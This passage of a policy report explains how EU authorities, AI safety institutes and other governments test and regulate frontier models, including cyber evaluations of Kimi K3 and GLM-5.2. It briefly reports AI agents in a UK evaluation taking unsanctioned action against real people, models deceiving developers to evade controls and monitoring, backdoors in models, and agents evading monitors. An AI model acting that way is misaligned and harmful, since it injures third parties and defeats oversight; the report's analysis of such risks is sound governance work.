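The Board has discussed laboratory incidents at several meetings. In September 2026, the Commission described new model capabilities and recent AI incidents to members, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026). In November, members discussed incidents again, along with the automation of AI research. They also endorsed new rules under which they will elect the chair for two years, the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports. Ireland chaired the November meeting because it held the Council presidency, which rotates every six months, so a two-year chair would have more time to follow a long investigation.

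### How member states have organised themselves

Each member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority. If it has several market surveillance authorities, one must serve as the single point of contact for the AI Office, other countries and the public. The deadline was 2 August 2025.

Governments have mostly assigned AI oversight to existing institutions, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025), a study of national laws and appointments. Many gave their data protection authority a role, but some did not. The contact point varies widely between countries. It is the cybersecurity agency in Italy, the consumer rights centre in Latvia and the communications regulator in Lithuania.

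**Germany** gave the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency), which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. Under a law in force since 29 July 2026, it supervises AI systems and serves as the central complaints body, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. The agency has long experience of regulating large technology companies, but testing a language model requires different skills from supervising a telephone network.

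Spain has a specialist AI agency, AESIA. An agency that deals only with AI can build testing skills faster than a department in a larger regulator, but it may know less about hospitals or hiring than the authorities that have supervised them for decades. In April 2026, the Commission's list still showed AESIA's appointment as awaiting final adoption.

**Ireland** spread the work across about 15 authorities, Kroet reported in September 2025. This means inspectors already know the sector they supervise, but each authority may need someone who can test an AI system, and a tool used in several sectors could end up with no authority taking responsibility for it. In April 2026, Ireland's contact point was the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment.

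Comparable figures for AI staff in the three countries are hard to find. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 70*, the Act requires governments to give their authorities enough resources and knowledgeable staff, and to check every year whether they need more. The Act sets no minimum number of staff. Ten capable testers in one agency could cover biological data, language models and security, but if they were spread across 15 authorities, at least five authorities would have none.

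The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline for appointments, the Commission's list contained contact points for only eight of the 27 member states. The April version also had eight entries, but it marked those for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as awaiting final adoption, so only five appointments were final.

Germany's law brings the number of settled appointments to at least six. The real number may be higher, because more countries could have made appointments since the spring and there appears to be no newer official count. But the process was unfinished when the AI Office gained its powers. Denmark still had no national supervisor in early August, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), so Danes had no national body to complain to. In November, member states were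 still updating the AI Board on their work to appoint authorities. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a country that has missed the deadline.

The delay also affects model supervision. A national authority that wants the AI Office to investigate a company's own tool has to send its request through the country's contact point. Without a contact point, the authority has no clear formal way to make the request. The AI Office may also hear less about faults that show up only when a model is part of a product.

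### Central or national supervision

The case for central supervision is strongest for the models themselves. Only a few companies make systemic-risk models, and testing them takes rare skills and expensive equipment. If 27 authorities could each demand access, providers would have to answer the same questions repeatedly and protect dangerous test results in 27 places. A small country would also struggle to make a large company cooperate.

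The Parliament and Council justified central supervision of AI systems by citing the systems' reach and the need for coherence with the Commission's existing powers. In the recruitment example, if one company made both the model and the tool, central supervision would let AI Office staff compare the model's file with the tool's behaviour without making a formal request to another authority. The Parliamentary Research Service warned that the mostly decentralised system could lead to uneven enforcement. A tool that Germany had ordered off the market might face no inspection in a country without a functioning authority.

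Critics of central enforcement doubt that the Commission has the speed or resources for it. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said the Commission's working methods didn't suit such a fast-changing field and that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like. Uuk's newsletter also cites a New York Times article that put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people, close to the 36 Stan counted in the evaluation unit in July. The Omnibus tells the Commission to provide adequate staff, money and equipment, but only in a recital, which gives no figure and makes the resources subject to the normal budget process.

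The new requests could add noticeably to the AI Office's workload. If each of the 27 countries sent just one every three months, the office would receive 108 a year and have to give a reasoned answer to each within four months. These requests concern AI systems, so staff other than the model testers may handle them, but both groups would draw on the same budget.

National authorities may also notice problems that the AI Office would miss. They speak the local language, receive complaints from the people affected and can visit a hospital to see how its doctors use a tool. The Future of Life Institute also argues that, because the Commission will mainly check whether signatories follow the Code, outside pressure from national authorities and others may be important for exposing breaches.

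Supervising models in one place seems clearly right, because splitting the work among several authorities would multiply the cost without adding much knowledge. The split in supervision of AI systems is harder to defend. It depends largely on who owns the model, which matters little to a rejected job applicant, and two identical recruitment tools can have different supervisors and very different waiting times. A shorter deadline for urgent requests would reduce the difference in waiting times without undoing the Omnibus.

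Exchanging staff could also help. In September, the AI Board discussed temporarily sending staff from national authorities to the European Data Protection Supervisor. A similar programme at the AI Office would give it extra staff and let national inspectors learn how to test models. Those inspectors could then work out more often whether a fault came from the model before asking the AI Office for help.

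## The part played by AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study how to test them. Most of them can't order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or pay a fine, but they can influence what regulators require because the rules on model evaluation leave many details unspecified. The Code, for example, calls for elicitation that is at least "state of the art" but doesn't specify which techniques qualify. An official deciding whether a provider met that standard needs to know what careful testers elsewhere are doing, and many of those testers work at the institutes.

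AI safety institutes can also benefit from their lack of enforcement power, because a developer may be more willing to show an unreleased model to a scientific partner than to an authority that can fine it 3 percent of its turnover.

### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has tested advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of the trends it has seen. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI has £66 million a year, has priority access to computing power and pays higher salaries than the rest of the civil service.

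UK AISI relies on agreements with developers because no British law obliges them to give it their models. It has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have agreed to work with the institute as part of broader memoranda of understanding with the British government.

The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the commerce secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

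CAISSI also works through voluntary agreements. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour.

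In spring 2026, the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before and after release, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It had also renegotiated earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

The two institutes have often worked on the same models. In 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. They have since examined OpenAI's models for cyber, chemical and biological risks and red-teamed its agents, according to CyberScoop, and the work with NIST found two new vulnerabilities. A regulator would learn of such vulnerabilities only if the company or the institute reported them.

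Both institutes publish guidance and tools as well as test results. UK AISI has released software that keeps running each test until its estimate is precise enough. NIST has published work on the statistics of language model evaluations and on monitoring models after release. It is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about uplift studies, a method for which regulators have little detailed guidance.

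### Government tests in 2026

In July 2026, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes reported their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

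They used two tests. The first was ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws that OpenAI also used on GPT-6 Astra. The second was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers in which the model has to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model ran its own code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
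| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3 still scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, because the benchmark gives credit for intermediate steps. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, scored 24 percent and reached step 11 of the network attack on average.

A model that failed all 41 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to 7 percent on similar ones, by the method used earlier for 50 failed attempts. With one success in ten attempts at the network attack, the true rate is even less certain and could be anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 45 percent.

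The institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it initial access. Their simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a deliberately built route for the attack. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They had to switch off safeguards to test the American closed models, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

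A longer American study, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), examined a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found that the model's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and that its hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The model's safeguards gave mixed results, and NIST (2026) notes that people who run the model themselves can bypass them anyway.

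The American centre compares models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, one that ranks 400 points higher should solve it about 91 percent of the time. A single scale makes it easier for a regulator to see how far a model is behind the frontier. But the scale's precision depends on the tests used, and Kimi K3's position is based on ExploitBench alone.

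Institutes also help to build new tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. CAISSI worked on it with the company Scale AI, which ran about 30 models on the questions. The models generally got about half the answers right, and the best got about two-thirds. With 600 questions, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

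The results on refusals were more worrying. Scale expected models to refuse questions that carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dual-use, it usually answered. Scale and CAISSI have kept the test data private so that models can't learn the answers, which means a European regulator would need their cooperation to use the benchmark.

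### Institutes inside the EU

France opened its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025. It brings together four existing public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the digital regulation experts at PEReN, and LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing (LNE, 2025). LNE has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, so INESIA started with experienced testers, though much of their experience was with systems for narrower tasks such as image processing and robotics.

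Germany followed more than a year later, when its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI Safety and Security Institute. The government formally announced it on 31 August. For now it is a "virtual" institute in Berlin that borrows staff and expertise from the cybersecurity regulator, BSI, which covers security, and the Bundesnetzagentur, which covers safety. The government has not settled its long-term legal form or the full range of risks it will study.

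Pralle and colleagues see a problem in this arrangement because the new institute has no regulatory role, but both of its parent agencies do. Suppose a developer voluntarily tells the institute that its unreleased model can get past a common type of security software. The Bundesnetzagentur could learn of this through the institute and, if its own supervisory work required it, ask the Commission to use its enforcement powers against the developer. A developer that foresaw this might keep the finding to itself.

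One proposal is that the institute should share only general findings with the two regulators, and no confidential information about particular developers. Developers would then be more willing to cooperate, but the regulators might not learn of a specific danger that the institute had already found. An exception for imminent and serious harm would reduce that risk, provided that developers knew about the exception in advance.

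Pralle and colleagues argue that the German institute should also examine specialised models, which the AI Act's evaluation duty does not cover, such as genome models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Because national security remains each member state's responsibility, the institute has a reason to study risks to Germany that might not count as systemic for the EU.

Budget and salaries will affect how much of this the institute can do. German proposals for its budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, close to the British institute's budget. But ordinary public-sector salaries may be too low to attract people who can test the most advanced models. Pralle and colleagues therefore favour a state-owned company, which could pay more if the law exempted it from the usual pay limits.

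Spain's AI agency, AESIA, is a supervisory authority, so it plays a different part from the French and German institutes.

The AI Office has contact with these bodies but doesn't direct them. By early August 2026, the German institute's founding team was in touch with its British and French counterparts and with the AI Office. Germany's digital minister acknowledged the AI Office's competences under the Act in a joint statement with Britain, reproduced in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. The two countries agreed to share evaluation practice and align their research priorities, but Germany can't trade away or duplicate the Commission's exclusive power to enforce the rules on models.

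### The International Network

The institutes coordinate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government announced the new name and Britain's appointment as coordinator in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

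The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office represents the EU, and France also has its own seat. Germany has no seat, so its institute depends on the AI Office or bilateral agreements to take part in the network's work.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, sets out what members agreed on and what they did not. They agreed, for example, that testers should decide the purpose of an evaluation before they start, report each evaluation separately, state their uncertainty and write headline findings that non-specialists can follow. They also agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work better in one language than in another. In the EU, for instance,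 a model could refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in Estonian.

Members had not settled which tests deserve priority, how much testers should publish, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than just a model. They also left open whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm. The Code already requires its signatories to model each systemic risk, which settles that last question for them.

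The network met again in Seoul in July and completed its first guidance document, the guide to automated evaluation discussed earlier. Three members also published papers on open questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's argued for as much transparency as possible, with exceptions for dangerous material such as biological test questions and jailbreaks. INESIA recommended that testers with few resources first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then run a quick test and investigate further only if it finds something. Future guidance will focus on AI agents.

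### The same test in different laboratories

The network's members have also run tests together to see whether their results agree. In a 2024 pilot, the British, American and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, multilingual ability, and false statements about texts it was given. Small differences in method and in how each laboratory hosted the model affected the results.

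A larger exercise in 2025 tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The testers translated harmful requests and compared an AI grader's verdicts with those of human reviewers. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the AI grader's verdicts needed human checks. A third exercise tested agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber tasks.

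These exercises are more informative about testing methods than about the danger of any particular model. They show why an official can't directly compare scores from different laboratories, since chance alone can produce a large gap. Suppose two institutes test the same model, each drawing 100 hacking tasks from the same large pool, and the model solves 20 percent in one laboratory and 30 percent in the other. The gap would have to exceed about 12 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level.

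Differences in scoring can matter even more. OpenAI reported a score of 100 percent for Astra on ExploitBench, taking the best of five attempts at each flaw. Comparing that with Kimi K3's 32 percent requires checking how many attempts, which tools and how much time each model had. The joint British and American test avoided this problem by producing one set of results, so it doesn't show whether the two institutes would have agreed if they had worked separately.

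### From institute to rule

The Code gives the institutes one direct way to influence European requirements. When signatories look for systemic risks, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office, the scientific panel and other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose. The Code names the network, under its old name, as an example of such an initiative. If the network jointly found that agents were getting better at evading monitors, a signatory could therefore have to consider that risk, but it would still decide whether the risk was systemic for its own model.

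The AI Office controls this route because its endorsement is required. Its position is unusual, since it helps write the network's findings and then decides whether they should count in Europe.

Shared methods probably have more influence, because the Code's standards change over time and it has no official list of methods for meeting them. If ten governments recommend keeping full transcripts and separating the tasks used for elicitation from those used for the final score, a provider that does neither will have trouble defending its methods, even without a new rule from the AI Office. However, the network's guidance is for outside evaluators and covers only some kinds of test, so a provider could reasonably argue that parts of it do not apply.

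Published results can also help officials decide which models to examine. Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed the Code, so the AI Office doesn't receive Model Reports from them. If a model from such a company reached the EU market, an American or British test might provide the first independent evidence of its abilities. The Commission could consider the result when deciding whether to designate the model, and the scientific panel could cite it in an alert.

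The AI Office has arrangements with particular institutes. According to EU Reporter, the office and Singapore have agreed to exchange information, test general-purpose models together, develop tools and benchmarks, and cooperate on standards. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the office also collaborates with UK AISI, and the two have worked on shared approaches to measuring advanced abilities.

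*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examines how closely the AI Office and UK AISI should work together and distinguishes four levels of engagement: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. These levels are useful for dividing the work. For instance, the two bodies could jointly build a cyber range and tell each other which models they plan to test, while the AI Office kept its decisions about fines entirely separate.

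The relationship between the EU and Britain may become closer in 2027, when they plan to launch a digital partnership that could include AI safety. Shepherd (2026) reports in *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* that the details are still open, and the joint statement stresses each side's "regulatory autonomy". Britain could therefore help the EU test models without accepting the EU's rules.

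Staff exchanges can also spread methods between institutions. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). A similar exchange with the AI Office would be valuable because much of the skill in elicitation is practical. An official would learn more about spotting hidden refusals by spending a few months beside people who do it every week than from a written guide that recommends reading transcripts.

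### Access, secrecy and national interests

The institutes' main weakness is that they rely on companies to grant access voluntarily. A company can refuse to share a model, offer it for only a few days or withhold the version without safeguards. Pralle and colleagues note that even UK AISI has reportedly had difficulty accessing models before release. The institutes depend least on a company's consent when they test models that anyone can use, such as Kimi K3, but those models are already on the market.

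The Commission could fill part of this gap by using its powers under Article 92 to demand access that an institute can only request. It could appoint independent experts from an institute if they met the Commission's criteria, but the next company the institute approached might then see it as a less neutral partner.

Confidentiality encourages companies to cooperate with safety institutes, but it limits what anyone else can learn. CAISI has recently published assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but outsiders know little about its tests of unreleased American models. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 without disclosing the document, the metrics or the start date. The framework was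 still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). This secrecy prevents European officials from building on the American methods.

National priorities also determine what gets tested. CAISI's stated examples leave out discrimination and harmful manipulation, the latter being one of the Code's four specified risks. Its mandate includes protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and CAISI (2026) wrote that it would continue to advocate for US interests in the network. The AI Office, a member of the same network, enforces the kind of regulation that CAISI is supposed to resist. They can still agree on how to calculate a confidence interval, but they seem much less likely to agree on how much risk a company may take.

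Political control can also disrupt the work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the American centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the post. Companies and foreign partners that had been building a relationship with him had to start again with someone else.

Tests run by public bodies can also be unsafe. UK AISI disclosed that during one of its routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The case for a containment standard therefore applies to government laboratories as much as to companies, and will apply to the AI Office once it starts running its own tests.

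### Whether one government's test can count for another

Neither the Act nor the Code has a procedure for accepting another government's test as proof of compliance. A signatory could still include the results of such a test in its Model Report as evidence, and the AI Office could decide how much weight to give them.

Suppose UK AISI spends five days in February 2027 testing a new model for cyber risk and finds that it can't complete a network attack. The provider then gives the model a command line and more time to run, and releases it in the EU in March. The finding would be accurate for the February version, but the AI Office could learn little from it about the released product. The AI Office would need to know which version the institute tested, with which tools and safeguards, and how it tried to bring out the model's abilities. If the institute's agreement with the provider kept those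 details secret, the AI Office couldn't judge from the conclusion alone whether it applied to the released product.

If the institute had recorded the model completing the attack, the result would be easier to apply beyond the original test. The added tools would hardly make the model less capable, and the AI Office could act on the finding or repeat the test without first settling every question about elicitation.

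Governments and providers would save time if governments accepted good tests done elsewhere. If five governments each wanted 20 business days to test a model for the same risk, the provider would have to support 100 days of testing. With a common method and full records, one institute could run the test and the others could check the transcripts or repeat a sample. The coordinated evaluations that Britain and Canada are exploring could be a first trial of this approach. In the EU, the AI Office would still have to make its own legal decision, so the provider would need to let the institute share its records with a regulator. Some companies choose to work with institutes because the institutes are not regulators, and those companies may refuse.

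## What other governments require

Companies that release a model in the EU usually release it elsewhere too, and other governments' rules on testing vary widely. Some require developers to publish what they tested, China sets pass marks, and the United Kingdom relies on voluntary cooperation.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a "frontier model" using more than 10^26 operations, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). That is ten times the EU's threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would be a systemic-risk model in the EU but would not be covered by the Californian law. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers",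 whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The list does not include harmful manipulation, one of the four risks in the EU's Code.

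When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include these in a system card. SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators, so a developer could comply by reporting that none took part.

SB 53 doesn't prescribe any test either. Developers choose their own methods but can face a penalty for failing to follow the framework they published. California's Attorney General can sue a company that promises an uplift study before every release and then skips one, but a breach would be very hard to prove if the company had promised only to "evaluate models appropriately". The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, and researchers already consider vagueness the main fault in their frameworks.

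The law is clearer than the EU's AI Act about unreleased models. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The duty to report incidents also covers models that a company has not released. Developers have 15 days to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
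- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

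Most of these definitions are hard to meet. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, as far as is known, so OpenAI would have had to report it in California only if its models had also deceived the company in the way the law describes. The EU's Code counts a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in itself. But California's rule on deception covers some near misses, which the Code's deadlines do not.

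The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, that is about 0.003 percent of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3 percent under the EU's AI Act.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, because she thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law close to California's. As in California, most duties fall on large developers, which must publish and follow their safety frameworks, and the law doesn't prescribe a test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the maximum penalty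 as $1 million per violation, the same as California's. The deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's. Hochul's office gave it as 72 hours when she signed the original Act.

The more important difference may be who enforces the law. The New York Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, has broad powers to make and enforce rules. It could therefore require more detail about developers' tests without the legislature amending the law.

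Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026). The report calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But publication helps only if someone can act on what it reveals. In California, a reader may learn that a company ran a weak test, but no state official can order the company to run a better one.

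### Fixed numbers in China

China's security standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and has no compute threshold. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation.

The "T" in the standard's number marks it as formally a recommendation, but the standard matters because of China's filing process. Under the Interim Measures of 2023, the binding rules on generative AI, a company that wants to offer such a service to the public must assess its safety and file it with the authorities. Officials review the assessment and may test the service themselves, so filing works much like applying for a licence. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*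 describes an earlier draft of the standard as a supporting document that makes the Interim Measures more specific and practical.

The standard lists 31 risks and describes three question-and-answer tests:

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
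| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Testers must update the question banks at least once a month. The bank for harmful content must include at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks that concern political content and discrimination, and at least 20 on each other risk. Training data must also pass a manual check of at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, at least 96 percent of which must be acceptable.

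Fixed numbers like these are easy to check. An official can count the questions, draw a new sample and compare the result with the pass mark, without having to decide what the "state of the art" is. A small company can also find out before it files whether its model is likely to pass. The limit on refusals is sensible because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score for harmful content. The EU's Code has no comparable limit.

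However, a single pass mark can hide serious failures. If a risk accounts for 50 of the 2,000 questions, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could give an unacceptable answer to all 25 and still score 97.5 percent. A model just below the pass mark can also pass by chance. If its true rate of acceptable answers is 89 percent, it has about a one in six chance of passing a check of 1,000 questions.

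The tests reveal even less about dangerous capabilities. The 31 risks include false information, age discrimination, trade secrets and privacy. None specifically concerns biological weapons, hacking or loss of control, although some harmful answers on those subjects would count as endangering national security or as illegal content. More importantly, the tests measure only what the model writes in answer to a set of questions and don't require any elicitation, so a model that could break into a company's network might pass easily.

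A 90 percent pass mark would also make little sense for the worst harms, because a model could pass while giving useful answers to one in ten questions about making a nerve agent. The same failure rate may be tolerable for rudeness in a chatbot.

Companies can also train their models to pass the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then retesting it, and it doesn't require testers to keep the final questions out of training. Monthly updates reduce the problem only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

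Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei helped draft the standard. Their involvement probably made the numbers more practical, but it also gave them a say in the scores their own models have to reach. CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because its AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

### Delegated detail in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). Officials presented the safety duties for frontier AI as a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The EU's duties had already applied for more than five months, though South Korea may be the first single country with such duties in national law.

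South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves much of the detail to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Article 32 contains the safety duties for what the Act's enforcement decree calls "high-performance" AI, while Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact" AI, which the Act defines by its use. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can belong to both groups and have to meet both sets of rules.

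In South Korea, the threshold for high-performance AI is 10^26 total operations, according to a ministry notice summarised in Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Companies above it may have to manage risks throughout a system's life and report to the ministry on how they did so. A further notice on safety adds other criteria for which systems are covered. Its draft set out how companies should identify, assess and reduce risks, manage incidents and report within set times, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The draft describes a process, much as the EU's Code does, and leaves companies to choose the tests.

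The main advantage of delegation is speed. South Korea's ministry can revise a notice when testing methods improve, without asking parliament to amend the Act. The EU's Code is similarly flexible, but the South Korean ministry writes the detail itself, so the quality of the rules depends heavily on how well its staff understand model testing.

Enforcement has started gently. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to be flexible and to suspend fines temporarily. The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won (less than €20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer.

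### Voluntary testing in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no dedicated AI law. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. Testing therefore still depends on UK AISI's voluntary agreements with developers.

Even if the institute found a serious weakness in a model, the developer could release it without breaking any AI law. But British users benefit indirectly from other countries' rules. If a company evaluates a model in order to sell it in the EU, the safeguards it adds will usually protect people in Britain too.

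### Federal bills in the United States

No federal law requires developers to test their models for catastrophic risk, but Congress considered several proposals in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have barred states from regulating model development for three years. Many state laws on chatbots and other uses of AI would have survived, but California's and New York's frontier laws might not have, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). One safety group criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

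On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced part of that plan separately as the FRONTIER Act. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still showed no further action in September. The bill had not become law by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

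The bill sorts developers by compute and money, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains. Each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table:

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents |
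| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a framework; pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessments |

Counting spending would cover companies that California's revenue test excludes. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion on AI but earned only $100 million in three years would be a large developer under the bill but not under SB 53.

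The evaluators, called independent verification organisations, would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require each applicant to choose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods and submit them in a plan. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only if the applicant was independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan was adequate.

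An evaluator would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. It would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had pointed out the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This gives evaluators a strong reason to be careful, and a more direct one than the EU's planned scoring system provides. King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensing keeps the law flexible because Congress doesn't have to write technical standards into it.

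Under the bill, developers would still choose and pay their evaluators. The bill provides for conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report to Congress on evaluators' independence, but neither would remove the financial pressure on them.

The bill also defines how much risk is acceptable, which the EU's Code leaves to providers. A developer's safeguards must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could meet this test while remaining very dangerous. Evaluators would also have to estimate a model's value to the economy, which requires different skills from hacking.

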